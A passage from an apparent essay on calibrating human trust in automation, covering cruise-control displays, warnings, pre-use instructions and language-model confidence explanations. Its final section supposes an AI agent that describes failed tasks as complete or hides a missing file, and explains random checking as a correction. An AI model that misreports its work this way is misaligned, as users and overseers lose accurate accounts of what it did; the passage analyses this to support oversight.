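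Confidence information might also reduce the effect of small faults, since operators should lose less trust in the aid over an error that it had marked as doubtful. McGuirl and Sarter's result is consistent with this but does not confirm it, because estimates of the aid's accuracy could become more precise through either higher or lower ratings.

A constant stream of confidence figures gives operators one more thing to watch. Taylor, in a presentation on trust calibration, summarises work by Okamura and Yamada (2020), who recommend showing cues only when a person's trust clearly needs correcting. In their experiment, any kind of cue led to better calibration than none. This approach is difficult because the system must first detect that someone's trust is wrong. It could check whether people rely on it when they would do better alone, or refuse its help when it would do better. Someone who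 gets both kinds of case right needs no cue.

### Warning drivers or keeping them informed

Adaptive cruise control has limited braking power, and drivers must take over when the car ahead brakes too hard for it. Designers can warn drivers at that moment or continuously show how close the system is to its limit.

Bare warnings can work well when they have only one likely meaning and the driver knows what to do. In an experiment for NHTSA, drivers warned that cruise control had exceeded its braking limit could take over effectively. How close drivers came to a collision and how hard they braked at most were about the same with four warning strategies. In severe situations, drivers braked later than those without cruise control only when the warning combined a visual signal, a sound, a vibrating seat and a brief pulse of the brakes, so adding signals evidently doesn't always make drivers react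 faster.

Seppelt and Lee's 2006 experiment tested a continuous display, a yellow shape whose position, height and width changed with the gap to the car ahead and how fast the gap was closing. The shape was a triangle when the driver was catching up or the speeds matched, and a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the limit of the system's braking. In rain, which interfered with the sensor, the yellow faded toward grey, and the shape froze whenever the sensor lost the car ahead.

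Twenty-four drivers took part, some with the display and some with no display. Each completed four 20-minute drives, two with cruise control available. On each of these two, the system could fail up to 44 times, either because the car ahead braked too hard in heavy traffic or because rain blocked the sensor. Most failures were small, and the mildest were barely perceptible.

In traffic, drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently when the system reached its limit. They had no collisions, compared with five for the drivers without it. Seppelt and Lee report a p-value of 0.025 for this difference, but an exact calculation gives about 0.06, even if each of the five collisions involved a different driver. The braking times are better evidence for the display than the collisions are. In rain, the display had no significant effect on how drivers responded to failures, probably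 because most of them switched off the cruise control and so experienced few failures.

The experiment also gives some evidence on whether fuller reporting puts people off good automation. The display made small failures easier to see, but between failures, drivers who had it used the cruise control about as much as the others did, roughly two thirds of the time in both traffic and rain. This is encouraging, but Seppelt and Lee measured use rather than trust, and a non-significant difference among 24 drivers does not rule out a moderate effect.

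The information about the automation's limits may not have been what helped. The shape also showed the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed, which would be useful to anyone. It made drivers better at keeping their distance under manual control too, and the experimenters paid a bonus for doing that. Testing a display with the same shape but no dashed lines would show how much the information about limits added. The participants had learned what the lines were but not what they meant, so the display might also work better if that were explained.

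To show that a continuous display is better than a warning, a study has to compare the two. Seppelt and Lee (2019) did this in the first experiment of *Keeping the driver in the loop*, a study with 48 drivers. Drivers with continuous feedback relied on cruise control more appropriately than those with separate warnings, understood it better and more often acted before a failure became serious. A second experiment compared visual, auditory and combined displays, and the combined display did best. Seppelt and Lee conclude that cars should keep drivers informed instead of just alerting them to failures. A car could do both, since a driver who has looked away may still need the warning.

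Continuous information can take effort to use. Stanton's *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers* compares three displays for a cruise control that also works in stop-and-go traffic: an icon, a flashing icon, and a picture of what the radar had detected. With the radar picture, drivers correctly identified more of the changes the system had detected, but their workload was higher. For a fault that can't affect safety or output, the extra effort may not be worth it, and a record that operators can open when they have time would probably be enough.

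### Instructions before use

Operators could also learn about faults before they encounter them. Jieun Lee tested this in the driving study in her thesis. Fifty-six drivers aged 19 to 75 used a simulated car that steered, changed lanes and controlled its speed. All of them knew that the car might return control to them. Half also saw beforehand the screen that would appear when it did, and learned that the cause could be a sensor problem in heavy fog or rain, or a mechanical breakdown.

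On the third of four drives, the system switched itself off in a curve with five seconds' notice. The cause was sudden fog, a known limit of the system, for half of each group and a malfunction for the other half. Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 after the instructions, after a practice drive and after each of the four drives.

The detailed instructions made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.99). Lee had expected them to reduce the fall in trust after the failure, but that fall was not significant (p = 0.77), so there was little for them to prevent. With 28 drivers in each group, the study could also fairly easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. Because all the drivers knew that a handover might come, the study compared two amounts of warning and can't show what happens to people who had none.

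Trust rose significantly on the trouble-free fourth drive, by 8.8 points after the malfunction and 2.5 after the fog, but the difference between the two rises was not significant (p = 0.09).

Instruction seemed to help more in another driving simulation, in which some drivers learned that glare from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors and saw the car make a safe emergency stop during practice. Learning about this weakness did not seem to lower their trust before the main drive, which was about the same as that of uninformed drivers. After a malfunction, trust fell significantly among the uninformed drivers but not among the informed ones. However, each group had only about a dozen people, and the researchers did not directly compare the changes in trust between the groups. The practice stop may also have helped more than the explanation.

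Lee reviews earlier studies with differing results. In one, a detailed description of an automated car led to excessive trust. In two others, drivers who learned about the car's limits or possible critical situations started with less trust. Another found that trust was higher when drivers received information before a failure rather than afterwards. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a detailed description can cover what a car does well, where it fails, or both. Lowering initial trust helps a driver who expected the car to handle everything but harms one who already trusted it too little.

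Good instructions for the pasteurizer would group faults by what the operator should do about them. They could tell new operators that the flow display sometimes reads high for a minute, that a steady vat level confirms the pump is working, and that the pump needs attention if the reading stays high while the vat drains. Operators would then know how to interpret the small fault before they first saw it, and would not expect the pump to be perfect.

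### AI systems that report on their own work

People often learn what an AI system has done from the system's own reports, so those reports can raise or lower trust independently of how well the system did the work.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had people read a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and judge how likely the answers were to be right. The researchers compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to its answers. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Like Dzindolet and colleagues' explanations, these explanations raised trust without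 giving people a good reason for it.

When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement is more useful, because a warning on every answer that the model might be wrong could lower people's overall confidence to the right level but would not help them decide which answers to check. As with the icing aid, the method depends on the internal confidence being accurate.

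An agent that carries out a long task has more to report than its confidence. Suppose a user asks an agent to match 200 invoices with payments, and it can't open a file that contains 12 of them. It could report that the work is finished, which hides the fault, or that it "encountered some issues", which is a bare warning. Or it could report that it matched 188 invoices, that 12 are missing because one file would not open, and that the total is therefore incomplete. The user can work out what to do next only from the third report. The file may be easy to replace, but an incomplete total could do real harm if the user passes it on.

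An agent that reports all its failures can be at a disadvantage. If two agents each fail at 10 of 100 tasks, one might report all ten failures while the other reports five and describes the other five tasks as complete. A user who counts reported failures will think the second agent fails half as often. This is a more serious form of the milk plant's problem, because the unreported failures matter. Companies that choose agents by how few problems users see will favour agents that don't report all their failures.

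Checking a sample of the work can correct this. The second agent has described 95 tasks as complete, and five of them aren't. A user who checks 20 at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of those five. The same check on the first agent's 90 completed tasks would find nothing wrong, and the user would have good reason to trust its reports as well as its work.

Bainbridge foresaw part of this difficulty. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. She thought even that was impossible if people had brought in the computer because their own judgement wasn't good enough. She also asked who notices when an alarm system stops working. A user who looks only at the problems an AI agent reports will miss any it leaves out. A test result, a bank balance or a list of the files the agent opened can serve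 the same purpose as the vat level, as long as the agent doesn't produce that evidence itself.
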